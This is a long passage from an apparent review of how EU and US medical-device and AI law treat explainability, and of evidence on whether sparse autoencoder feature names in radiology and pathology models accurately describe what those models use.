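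In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay matters for explainability because the Act requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" without defining it, and companies were waiting for the standards to find out what this would mean in practice.

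Many devices will remain outside the high-risk rules even after that date. A device already on sale comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The Act also exempts AI that researchers develop and use solely for science, and this exemption probably covers nearly all the SAE studies described so far.

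Until August 2028, a company selling mammogram software in Europe must satisfy device law but not these additions. The MDR and IVDR require software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, and require the manufacturer to verify and validate it. Neither requires anyone to explain an individual output.

### What a hospital must be able to interpret

People who believe that the EU mandates explainable AI are usually thinking of Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority for non-personal purposes. Here that means the hospital or a doctor in private practice, and Article 13 gives patients nothing directly.

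Interpreting an output is different from knowing what caused it. Suppose that of 1,000 past patients with scores near 0.74, 300 developed cancer within a year. A radiologist who knows this can tell that a patient with a score of 0.74 has a risk of about 30%, even without knowing which features raised the score. Another radiologist who sees only the feature "mass in the left breast" knows a possible reason for the score but may misread it as a 74% risk. The first radiologist's understanding seems closer to what Article 13 requires.

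Under the Act, the instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". The most natural reading is that a company must describe an explanation tool if its product has one. If every high-risk system needed such a tool, the words "where applicable" would be largely unnecessary.

On a stricter reading, a regulator could argue that the general duty in Article 13 requires an explanation for some outputs, even though the list does not. Those outputs might be impossible to use appropriately without a reason, for example if the right treatment depends on which abnormality raised the risk. Article 8 also requires companies to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If reliable explanations of single outputs became routine, a product without them would be harder to defend.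 SAE panels are far from that kind of acceptance, since researchers still disagree about how to check the names.

Adding an SAE panel could create more work for the mammogram company under Article 13 than it saves. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", so if the company writes in them that the panel shows why the model gave its score, that must be correct. For a panel like Mammo-FM's, the company would have to explain that the sentence on the screen may describe something other than what raised the risk score.

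Advertising can add to this burden. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the company's claims in promotional and sales materials, and testing has to show that the system performs consistently for that purpose. If a company advertises "see why the AI is concerned" rather than selling only the score, a regulator therefore has good grounds to ask for evidence that the panel does this.

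Hospitals may get more use from another item on the list, which requires the instructions to disclose any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy. If a company found that its model did worse on images from one make of scanner, as Zafeiriou and colleagues did, it would have to tell the hospitals. Comparing results from several scanners would be enough to reveal the problem. An SAE could help explain why the scanner matters, but the hospital mainly needs to know which scanner to avoid.

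### What the person in charge must be able to do

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to supervise a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The manufacturer must build suitable measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to adopt, or both. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Like Article 13, Article 14 will be binding for devices from August 2028.

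Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". An SAE panel could be one of these tools, but the words "for example" and "available" make it hard to argue that Article 14 obliges anyone to provide one.

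The Act also requires companies to help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A persuasive explanation panel is therefore a questionable way to comply. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations reduce this bias or make it worse, and a company can't settle the question by pointing to its product's explanation screen.

Evidence of effective oversight has to come from people using the product. The mammogram company could give radiologists a set of cases in which some scores are wrong, and count how many they correct with and without the panel. If they correct more errors with the panel, that is evidence of the oversight Article 14 requires, even if the feature names are only roughly right. Perfectly faithful names would not make up for a panel that led radiologists to correct fewer errors. Article 14 depends on how an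 explanation affects its reader, which neither reconstruction accuracy nor feature removal can measure.

### What the regulator reads

Much of the evidence about how a model works goes into a file that clinicians and patients never see. Article 11 requires a company to prepare this file, the technical documentation, before it sells a high-risk system, and to keep the file up to date. The file must give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess whether the system complies. The company must keep it available for ten years, and officials must protect any confidential material they receive.

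Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. It must also assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret outputs, describe the testing, and include dated and signed test reports.

An engineer could describe the general logic of a mammogram model without an SAE. They might explain that an image encoder produces an embedding, that a second network turns it into a five-year risk, and that the model was trained to make accurate predictions on a particular set of patients. This description wouldn't reveal whether the model relies on the image background. Nothing in Annex IV clearly obliges the company to list the model's internal concepts, and the phrase about parameters is too vague to establish such a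 duty.

The duties that involve testing give the company better reasons to use an SAE. Article 9 requires it to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them through design where technically feasible. Article 10 requires it to examine its data for biases that could affect health and safety. Article 15 requires the system to be accurate and robust, including against errors in its operating environment and, where appropriate, adversarial images. All these duties apply to medical devices from August 2028.

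Feature removal could help with each of these. If removing a background feature changed many cancer scores, the company would have found a foreseeable risk. It might then collect more varied images or retrain the model. The file could include the original result, the repair, and a new test. The company could also provide the images and measurements behind a name such as "image background", so that a notified body would not have to take the name on trust.

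But the Act requires testing "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", whereas SAE researchers usually look through thousands of features, find a few interesting ones and then measure their effects. This helps them find possible problems but doesn't work well for proving that none exist. A company would need a second stage of testing. For example, it might decide in advance that sensitivity must not differ by more than two percentage points between scanners, then collect new images from each scanner and report whether the model passed.

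The second stage doesn't need an SAE. A company that thought of testing several scanners from the start could make the comparison without examining features first. An SAE is most valuable when it reveals a confounder that nobody had thought to test for. The AI Act doesn't require companies to use an SAE, and submitting an SAE study wouldn't excuse a company from testing accuracy.

Repeating the analysis could also be difficult, because SAEs are unstable between training runs. To check a result, a notified body would need the exact SAE, the test images and the rule for choosing features. A company could supply these much more easily than it could show that its feature names are the only correct ones. Removal evidence is therefore more likely to pass an outside check than a catalogue of names.

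### When a patient can ask for an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and for the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

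The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers only decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Most medical devices are high-risk through Annex I instead, so a woman whose mammogram software gave a misleading score would normally have no claim under Article 86. This is easy to miss because both groups are called "high-risk AI systems".

Annex III does include some health-related systems: those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, those that insurers use to price health insurance, and those that prioritise emergency calls or sort emergency patients by urgency. Some emergency triage software may also be a medical device, and Article 86 would then apply because the software is listed in Annex III.

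Article 86 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Patients probably won't be able to rely on the Article 86 right before then.

When the Article 86 right to an explanation does apply, the hospital could often satisfy it without looking inside the model. It might tell a patient that the software rated their symptoms as less urgent, that a nurse reviewed the rating, and that reported chest pain and normal blood pressure were the main considerations. An SAE could identify one of these considerations if its features represented what the model used. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, and a list of features would leave out what the nurse did.

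Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, provides a separate right, already in force, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about a person. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check indicated that she might not pay. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

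The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step in the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency claimed the information was a trade secret, the agency had to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

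The word "actually" makes this ruling the clearest support in European law for faithful explanations, because a reason that merely sounds right doesn't tell someone which procedure the company applied. The Court also wanted an explanation that an ordinary person could understand. A complete table of 16,384 features would therefore not be enough, even if every entry were accurate, and neither would a short, clear sentence that named the wrong feature.

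The Court's example also fits credit scores better than medical images. A credit agency might say that an extra €200 of monthly income would have changed the result. In a mammogram, the personal data include millions of pixels, and learning that one of them was too bright doesn't help anyone. The edited images that Qin and colleagues made from SAE features come closer to this kind of explanation because they show what change in the tissue would alter a prediction. A patient would still need a doctor to explain the image, and someone would have to check that the edit changed only the relevant tissue.

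This right is also limited in hospitals, because it applies most clearly to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a radiologist reads the mammogram, considers the score and decides what to do, the decision isn't solely automated. But in an earlier credit case, C-634/21, the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The patient's claim is therefore stronger when clinicians follow the software more automatically. For example, a hospital that sent every patient above 0.7 for a biopsy without a real review might have to explain the score.

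### Medical devices may leave the high-risk rules

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act might never apply directly to most medical devices. The high-risk duties apply alongside product law for products in Section A of Annex I, which currently includes medical devices. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, but the EU is supposed to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for them.

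On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a large reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, which would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. In *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, a column for device manufacturers, Trevino complains that commentators have focused on the MDR changes, including looser classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. The IVDR changes would have the same legal force, and the IVDR usually covers pathology software, the subject of much SAE research.

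Even if devices stayed in Section A, the classification changes could exempt some diagnostic software from Articles 13 and 14. A device is high-risk only if it needs a notified body, so those articles would not apply to any software that the reform put into a class that doesn't need one.

Device manufacturers favour the move to Section B. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, argues that device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, so a second set of rules would mostly duplicate this work. Companies also worry about finding a notified body qualified to assess a product under both laws. Delays could leave European patients without useful products that hospitals elsewhere can buy.

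This complaint has some merit, but the AI Act already contains partial remedies. A manufacturer can prepare a single technical file for both laws and include the AI tests in its existing procedures. The July 2026 regulation also lets the Commission limit duties in the AI Act where the corresponding device law protects patients equally well, and requires it to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The European Union presented this as a way to reduce duplication without lowering protection. The same regulation moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

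Patient advocates and other opponents of the move reply that device law lacks some of the protections in the AI Act. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, for instance, but has nothing as specific as the Act's passage on automation bias or its rules on representative training data. If devices moved to Section B before the Commission had written replacement rules, patients would have to rely on general safety duties.

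TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing organisations, raised similar objections in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, a September 2026 press release warning that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in keeping independent assessments. That doesn't make the warning wrong, but it is a reason to distinguish the claim that patients need certain protections from the claim that they need more outside testing.

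On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes the committee's text as largely keeping the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband was still warning about exemptions from the AI Act that day, which suggests that the text still included the move to Section B, or something close to it. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

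If they agree on the move before August 2028, the AI Act's transparency and oversight duties will never have applied directly to most devices. A developer who builds an SAE panel today to comply with Article 13 is preparing for a rule that is vague about explanations, won't apply for more than a year and a half, and may never apply directly to its product. Tests for confounders are a safer choice, because device law requires reliable performance whichever section devices are in.

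### Explanations in American device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, without a general requirement that they explain their outputs. Depending on the route to market, a company must show that its device is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence mainly covers the device's performance and how people will use it.

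For software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer, a binding FDA regulation requires a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, major components and limitations. The company also has to show that the device improves radiologists' performance. An SAE study could add detail to the description, but testing with radiologists would determine whether the product helps them. This is close to what Babic and colleagues wanted, which was to put clinical performance ahead of explanations.

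In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The intended readers include clinicians, patients, hospital managers and others who make decisions about the device. The principles define explainability as the degree to which someone can explain the logic in a way a person can understand.

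"When available" allows devices whose logic nobody can explain, as long as the company communicates the other information well. The principles are also non-binding recommendations. A company could cite an SAE as making some of the logic available, though a few named features are only a small part of it. If the names were wrong, publishing them would make the company less transparent, because readers would know less about the model than they thought.

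The same three regulators had published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. These recommend considering how well people can interpret the outputs of a model they work with, but they emphasize how the person and the AI perform together. Like Article 14 in Europe, this suggests that the main evidence should come from experiments with users.

US law comes closest to rewarding explanations in its exemption for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians make decisions. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the FDA updated its guidance on it in January 2026. Software that qualifies isn't legally a medical device, so it avoids device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

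This gives some companies a strong commercial reason to explain their products. The FDA recommends describing in plain language the data and methods behind a recommendation, along with relevant validation results and known limitations. For a tool that recommends a drug, the explanation might include the patient's test results and the applicable clinical guideline, both of which a doctor can look up. An SAE feature is harder to review because its name is a hypothesis about the model's internal activity, and the doctor has no independent source to check it against.

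Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, however good its explanations are. Congress excluded any software intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image", and the FDA counts pathology images among these. The exemption would therefore not cover any of the models for slides, X-rays and mammograms in the earlier sections. Mammogram software with an added SAE panel would still be a medical device. The 2026 guidance could not change this, because the exclusion is in the statute.

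A model that reads only text, such as the one Mu and Chen trained on discharge notes, avoids the problem with images but would still have to meet the other conditions, including independent review. Showing a doctor that a "palliative care" feature raised the predicted risk of death would help only partly, because the doctor could find the phrase in the notes but couldn't check how the model weighed it against everything else.

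In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers everything from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends that companies describe their models and data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and clearly tell users about limitations. The FDA planned to finish the guidance during the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Companies should confirm its current status before citing it, since a draft isn't meant for implementation. A final version would still only make recommendations, but companies that don't follow FDA guidance often have to defend their alternative.

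### Text for users and tests of the model

The legal duties differ in what a company or hospital would have to produce. An explanation written for a clinician can satisfy some of them, but others require measurements of the model or of people using it, regardless of what the software shows its users.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Legal force for medical devices | What mainly satisfies it |
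|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospitals and clinicians | Binding from August 2028, unless devices move to Section B | Text for users, backed by test results |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | Same as Article 13 | Product design, training and tests with users |
| AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Authorities and notified bodies | Same as Article 13 | Tests of the model and its data |
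| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities and notified bodies | Same as Article 13 | Description of the design, with test reports |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Doesn't cover most devices | Text about the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to certain automated decisions | Binding now | Text that matches the procedure applied |
| MDR and IVDR | Notified bodies and authorities | Binding now | Tests and clinical evidence |
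| US rule on software for suspicious lesions | FDA | Binding now | Tests of the model and its readers |
| 2024 transparency principles | Clinicians, patients and others | Not binding | Text for users |
| US decision-support exemption | Clinicians | Closed to software that analyses images | Text that clinicians can review independently |

An SAE panel belongs with the text for users, and it is almost always optional. The company could often meet the same duty with a good manual that gives accuracy figures, lists known failures and explains what the score means. GDPR Article 15 differs because it can require an explanation of a particular result. That explanation must describe what the system actually did, and the hardest thing to establish about a feature name is whether it does this.

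Feature removal belongs with the tests of the model. The testing duties are stricter, and several already apply, but they let the company choose its methods. To use an SAE for both purposes, the mammogram company could first remove a suspected background feature and measure the effect on the risk score. It could then test the model on new images with different backgrounds, put both results in the regulator's file, and warn hospitals about any remaining loss of accuracy. A radiologist could act on a warning such as "less accurate on images from scanner B" without seeing the feature that prompted the test.

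## Whether feature names describe what the model uses

Suppose a diagnostic tool reports heart failure and gives "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) as a reason. This explanation is true only if the feature behind the label responds to a single concept, the label names that concept correctly, and the model used the feature to reach its diagnosis. A feature can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a feature that responds only to chest drains may strongly affect the diagnosis but be mislabeled "pleural effusion" because patients with drains often have fluid around the lung. Another feature may detect the fluid perfectly but have no effect on the diagnosis. Most studies test only one or two of these conditions.

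### Whether a feature stands for one concept

The most direct way to check feature names is to ask experts. Hossain, Bell and colleagues, who built *Histoscope*, trained a TopK SAE on embeddings of colorectal tissue. In a blinded study, two pathologists judged whether each feature's panel of images showed a single concept. The software also classified the features by how well each one picked out a single diagnostic class. The pathologists found a single concept in all 50 features that the software had labelled monosemantic, but also in 32 of the 38 that it had labelled polysemantic.

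Those figures add up to 82 of 88 panels, or 93%, but the abstract reports 82% overall. The numbers would fit if there were 100 panels and the pathologists rejected the other 12, but this is only a guess, because the abstract doesn't mention any other panels. In that case, the result would be more impressive than 82% suggests if the 12 were deliberately mixed panels added as a check, and less impressive if they were ordinary features that the software couldn't classify.

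The SAE's model card, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, lists 49,152 features, with 250 active on each patch, so even 100 panels would cover only about 0.2% of the dictionary. Even if every feature were monosemantic, someone would still have to choose which few of the 250 names to show a pathologist.

The software went wrong mostly on tissue patterns that occur in several diagnoses. This is a warning for Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, who also used diagnostic labels to measure monosemanticity. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with reports. They calculated each feature's correlation ρ with each of 14 labels, turned the correlations into shares, and took the entropy of the shares:

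pⱼ = |ρⱼ| / (|ρ₁| + … + |ρ₁₄|)

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₁₄ log₂ p₁₄)

The entropy H is 0 if a feature correlates with only one label, and about 3.8 if it correlates equally with all 14. The average was 2.25 for the SAE's features, a small improvement on 2.38 for MedCLIP's original numbers. A feature that correlated equally with n labels and no others would have an entropy of log₂ n, so these averages correspond to about 4.8 and 5.2 labels.

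Entropy is also hard to interpret. A feature that responds only to enlarged hearts will correlate with the label for fluid in the lungs too, because heart failure causes both, so its entropy will be high even though it stands for one concept. The pathologists' judgements are slower to collect, but they don't have this problem.

### Whether the name fits

The usual way to test a name is to give a language model the name and a mix of inputs, some of which activate the feature, and ask which inputs match. Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma name features from X-rays that strongly activated them and then take this test, in which guessing scores 50%. Twenty-one distinct names scored at least 70%, and the best scored 82%. Only two names for MedCLIP's original numbers scored at least 70%.

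But the SAE had 8,192 features to name, while MedCLIP had 512. If the team scored every feature, 21 of the SAE's (0.26%) and 2 of MedCLIP's (0.39%) got good names. This slightly understates the SAE's rate, because the 21 exclude duplicates and about 30% of its features were never active. Still, the SAE seems to have produced more good names mainly because it had more features.

About half of the 21 names combine separate findings, as in "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (fluid in the lungs with an enlarged heart). Such a name can score well on the test even if half of it is wrong. Suppose a feature responds only to fluid in the lungs, but 80 of the 100 test images that activate it also show an enlarged heart. Another 100 images don't activate it and show neither finding. A judge who applies the combined name strictly will accept 80 of the images that activate the feature and reject all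 100 that don't, for an accuracy of 90%, which is higher than any of the 21 real names scored. A clinician who saw the name beside a diagnosis might look for an enlarged heart, even though the feature doesn't respond to heart size.

Images with a large heart and clear lungs would expose the mistake. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend testing with such hard cases in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies of language-model SAEs. They count a name as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is a selection of inputs that activate the feature, as is true of nearly all of SAE-Rad's names. Correct predictions on new inputs are moderate evidence, and hard cases provide stronger evidence.

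*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* reports the most complete test of feature names in a medical model. Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly every feature instead of a selection. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model. GPT-4o named each feature from 50 text examples, some of which activated it. A language model then used the name to predict whether the feature would be active on each of up to 200 new examples.

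The process produced names for 99.5% of the features. Only 288 names, or 1.8%, had an F1 score above 0.75, while 7,500, or 46%, scored below 0.5, which is what coin flips would achieve. Even 0.5 is a low bar. A name vague enough to fit every example would have perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67. Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, which means the names tended to be too broad. These examples show the range, with the names slightly shortened:

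| Name | F1 |
|---|---|
| Chest tube placement or removal | 0.96 |
| Use of "however" in clinical findings | 0.93 |
| Aortic tortuosity or calcification | 0.89 |
| Comparison of current and earlier images (17 features) | 0.50 |
| Enlarged heart, often with changes in the lung's blood vessels | 0.43 |

The last row is the most worrying for clinical use. The name sounds like something a radiologist would write, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording that it predicts the feature's activity worse than coin flips would. Hiding every name that scored below 0.75 would hide 98% of the features.

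These scores may understate how interpretable the features are. GPT-4o was given only text, because the team doubted that it could read X-rays reliably, so some features may have a clear visual meaning that it missed. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that a model with better knowledge of radiology could find more interpretable features. Until someone tries this, it's unclear how many of the 7,500 features have no simple meaning and how many were just badly named.

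Clinicians might also draw conclusions from a feature name that doesn't appear. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, were active on new passages similar to the ones that had activated them. Another language model wrote the new passages. Of 1,347 features with naming scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

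Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why some passages failed to activate a feature. In a blinded check, people rated 79% of those passages as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples.

One known reason a feature fails to activate on text it describes is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in its place. For example, "pleural effusion" might be missing from a list of active features because "right-sided pleural effusion" is active, and a display that showed only some of the names could leave out both. A missing name is therefore poor evidence that the patient doesn't have the finding. Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries missed more of the relevant text on average, so adding features to get more precise names could make this problem worse.

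### Names from a model with random weights

A name can pass these tests even if the model has learned nothing. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. According to *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025), the features had naming scores very similar to those of features from trained models. *SplInterp* calls this a "dead salmon" experiment, after a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics seemed to show activity in a dead fish.

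A random network hasn't learned anything about language, but it still passes on information about its input. For example, if the word "however" always produces a similar pattern of activity, an SAE can find a feature for it, and a language model can name that feature correctly.

A good average score isn't evidence that training taught the model the named concepts or that the model uses them, though names from trained models can still be accurate. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, but note that the scores were similar in several of the settings tested, not necessarily all.

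Wesp and colleagues used their random copy of BiomedParse to check monosemanticity rather than naming. Across SAE settings, DINOv3 scored from 0.356 to 0.714, always above the random copy, which scored from 0.038 to 0.202. BiomedParse itself scored from 0.036 to 0.394, which overlaps with the random copy's range, so the claim that the random copy scored well below both trained models is too strong. A company that reports naming scores for a medical model could run the same check by naming features from an untrained copy.

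Large dictionaries also produce chance correlations between features and labels. MedSAE has 8,192 features and 14 labels, which makes 114,688 pairs to test. Even if no pair were truly correlated, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,150 of them on average.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) presents a way to limit these false findings. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but no information of its own about the label. The method keeps a feature only if that feature predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy does. On movie reviews labelled positive or negative, 129 of the 512 most active features passed when the target was at most 10% false findings on average.

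Enkhbayar's experiment tests only whether a feature helps predict the label. It never changes the language model, so it can't show whether the model uses the feature, although Enkhbayar describes the selected features as genuine computational patterns. A medical version of the experiment could reduce the number of features that match a disease by chance, but a feature that tracks scanner tint would still pass if tint predicted the disease in that dataset.

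### Different dictionaries for the same model

SAE training begins from random values, which depend on a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary of features is a useful way to break down a model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

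In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) questioned whether features are basic units. They trained a second SAE on the directions that the first had learned, and it broke many of them into smaller parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So an SAE feature can have a clear name without being one of the model's basic units.

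In a medical model, one dictionary might have a single feature for fluid in the lungs with an enlarged heart, while another has a separate feature for each. Both could reconstruct the same embedding well. If a company retrained its SAE, the displayed explanation might change even though the X-ray, the diagnostic model and the diagnosis stayed the same. The company would have to keep the dictionary fixed or retest the feature names after every change.

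This is a smaller problem for developers. If one SAE out of five finds a feature for a particular scanner, the developers can still investigate it, and the other four SAEs' failure to find it doesn't weaken the evidence. Training on known concepts can also make the results more stable, as Zafeiriou and colleagues found with their gland shapes. But stability doesn't show that a name is correct. Ten SAEs trained on slides from the same hospital could all learn the same mixture of tumour and scanner tint. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that finding a feature repeatedly does not validate its meaning.

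### Whether the model uses the feature

The tests on Gleason grading and mammograms removed features to see whether the output changed. Bouzid and colleagues tested MAIRA-2 by steering, adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction while the model writes. If the feature named for pleural effusions works as its name suggests, adding it should make the report mention fluid and change little else. They tested some of the best-named features this way on 7,906 cases and had a language model judge the changes.

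For the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the way its name implied. On average, about 35% didn't change at all. Adding the pleural effusion feature produced both intended and unintended changes in 27.4% of reports. One report gained a small effusion, as expected, but also a possible partial lung collapse, which often accompanies fluid.

Another feature, named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", had a naming score of 0.86, and the name described the text around the feature well. In one case, adding the feature introduced a collapsed lung and a second effusion into the report, but no mention of a phone call. More than half of the reports changed in ways unrelated to the name, and almost none changed as the name implied. Radiologists phone colleagues about urgent findings such as a collapsed lung, so the feature may stand for urgency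 or for the findings themselves.

The experiment doesn't show that MAIRA-2 ignores these features. If a report already mentions an effusion, adding the effusion feature should leave the report unchanged. Adding the same amount at every word is also crude. Bouzid and colleagues can't say whether the SAE, the steering, the names or the language model that judged the changes caused most of the failures.

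*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains why a name can fit a feature's inputs but not its effects. Names usually come from inputs that activate the feature, so they describe what the encoder detects, not what the decoder direction adds to the model's activations.

Liu and Deng calculated which words each decoder direction made more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features favoured a coherent group of words. They then removed such features in two models. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the predicted word's score more than removing a similarly strong feature without a coherent group. Some of the other features may affect the model in ways that no short name would capture, such as changing which earlier words it attends to.

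The same idea is easy to apply to a diagnostic model whose score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. If w is the list of weights, a feature with activation zᵢ and direction dᵢ adds zᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the score. A screen could show this contribution beside each feature's name, so clinicians would at least know which features raised the score. More complicated models have no equally simple formula.

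Editing a model's activations can also make it look as if the model uses a feature when it doesn't. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which an edit sent information along a route the model did not normally use.

Removing a feature that tracks a medical finding can change a model's score even if the model ignores that finding. Suppose a diagnostic model's embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 if there is fluid around the lung and 0 otherwise, and the model ignores it. The second is the model's score, which is 0 for every real image, with or without fluid. A feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6), and its activation is 0.8 whenever there is fluid. Removing it subtracts 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6), which changes the embedding from (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48). The score falls from 0 to −0.48 because the feature's direction has a nonzero second component, so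 the fall doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on the fluid.

An SAE would be unlikely to learn exactly this direction, because (1, 0) would reconstruct the embeddings better. Real features can still point partly in directions that never occur in the embeddings of normal images. Comparing real images that differ only in the fluid would reveal the problem here, because their scores would be identical. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that strong evidence that a model uses a feature requires tests that change the meaning of the input as well as tests that edit the activity. MedSAE includes neither kind of test, so its feature names don't show what MedCLIP uses.

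### Starting from a list of names

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SCOPE, that avoids naming features afterwards by starting with a fixed list of names. SCOPE, which isn't an SAE, uses 989 terms for visible tissue patterns, taken from the captions of educational pathology videos. An encoder trained on images and text gives each term a direction. SCOPE then approximates the embedding of a whole slide as a sum of about 25 of these directions and calculates how much each one contributes to a classifier's output. A language model turns the results for a group of slides into a paragraph.

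Lazard and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, such as telling apart types of lung or kidney cancer, where pathologists already know what distinguishes the groups. A language model scored each paragraph against a reference description, and its scores correlated closely with a pathologist's (0.87).

| How the terms were chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| All terms, scored by similarity to each patch | 0.11 |
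| The 25 most similar terms for each patch | 0.31 |
| Sparse sum for each patch | 0.47 |
| Sparse sum for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Scoring every term by similarity, known as a dense explanation, did no better than chance. The toy embedding (0.6, 0.8) from the start helps explain why. Its similarity is 1.0 to scanner tint, 0.8 to lymphocytes and 0.6 to plasma cells, so all three seem to be present. With 989 terms, many more can seem to be present by accident. A sparse sum reproduces the embedding with few terms, and here scanner tint alone is enough. The dense explanation's chance-level result is good evidence that sparsity helps, whether or not the directions come from an SAE.

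The results were less consistent on slides from another collection. The score stayed at 0.52 for one type of lung cancer and rose from 0.49 to 0.58 for another. It fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for a breast cancer subtype and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a colorectal one. That collection had only 261 breast slides and 73 colorectal slides, compared with 1,343 lung slides, so it may not have contained all the patterns in the reference descriptions.

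These scores measure agreement with what pathologists know, which can differ from what the classifier used. If a classifier relied on blur, an explanation that correctly named blur would score badly, while a plausible one about cells could score well. SCOPE is also unlikely to mention blur, because the team removed terms that don't describe tissue. One version partly avoids this problem by making the classifier use only the listed terms, so the terms determine its output, though they could still be wrong for the image. This version's AUC was about two points lower on average.

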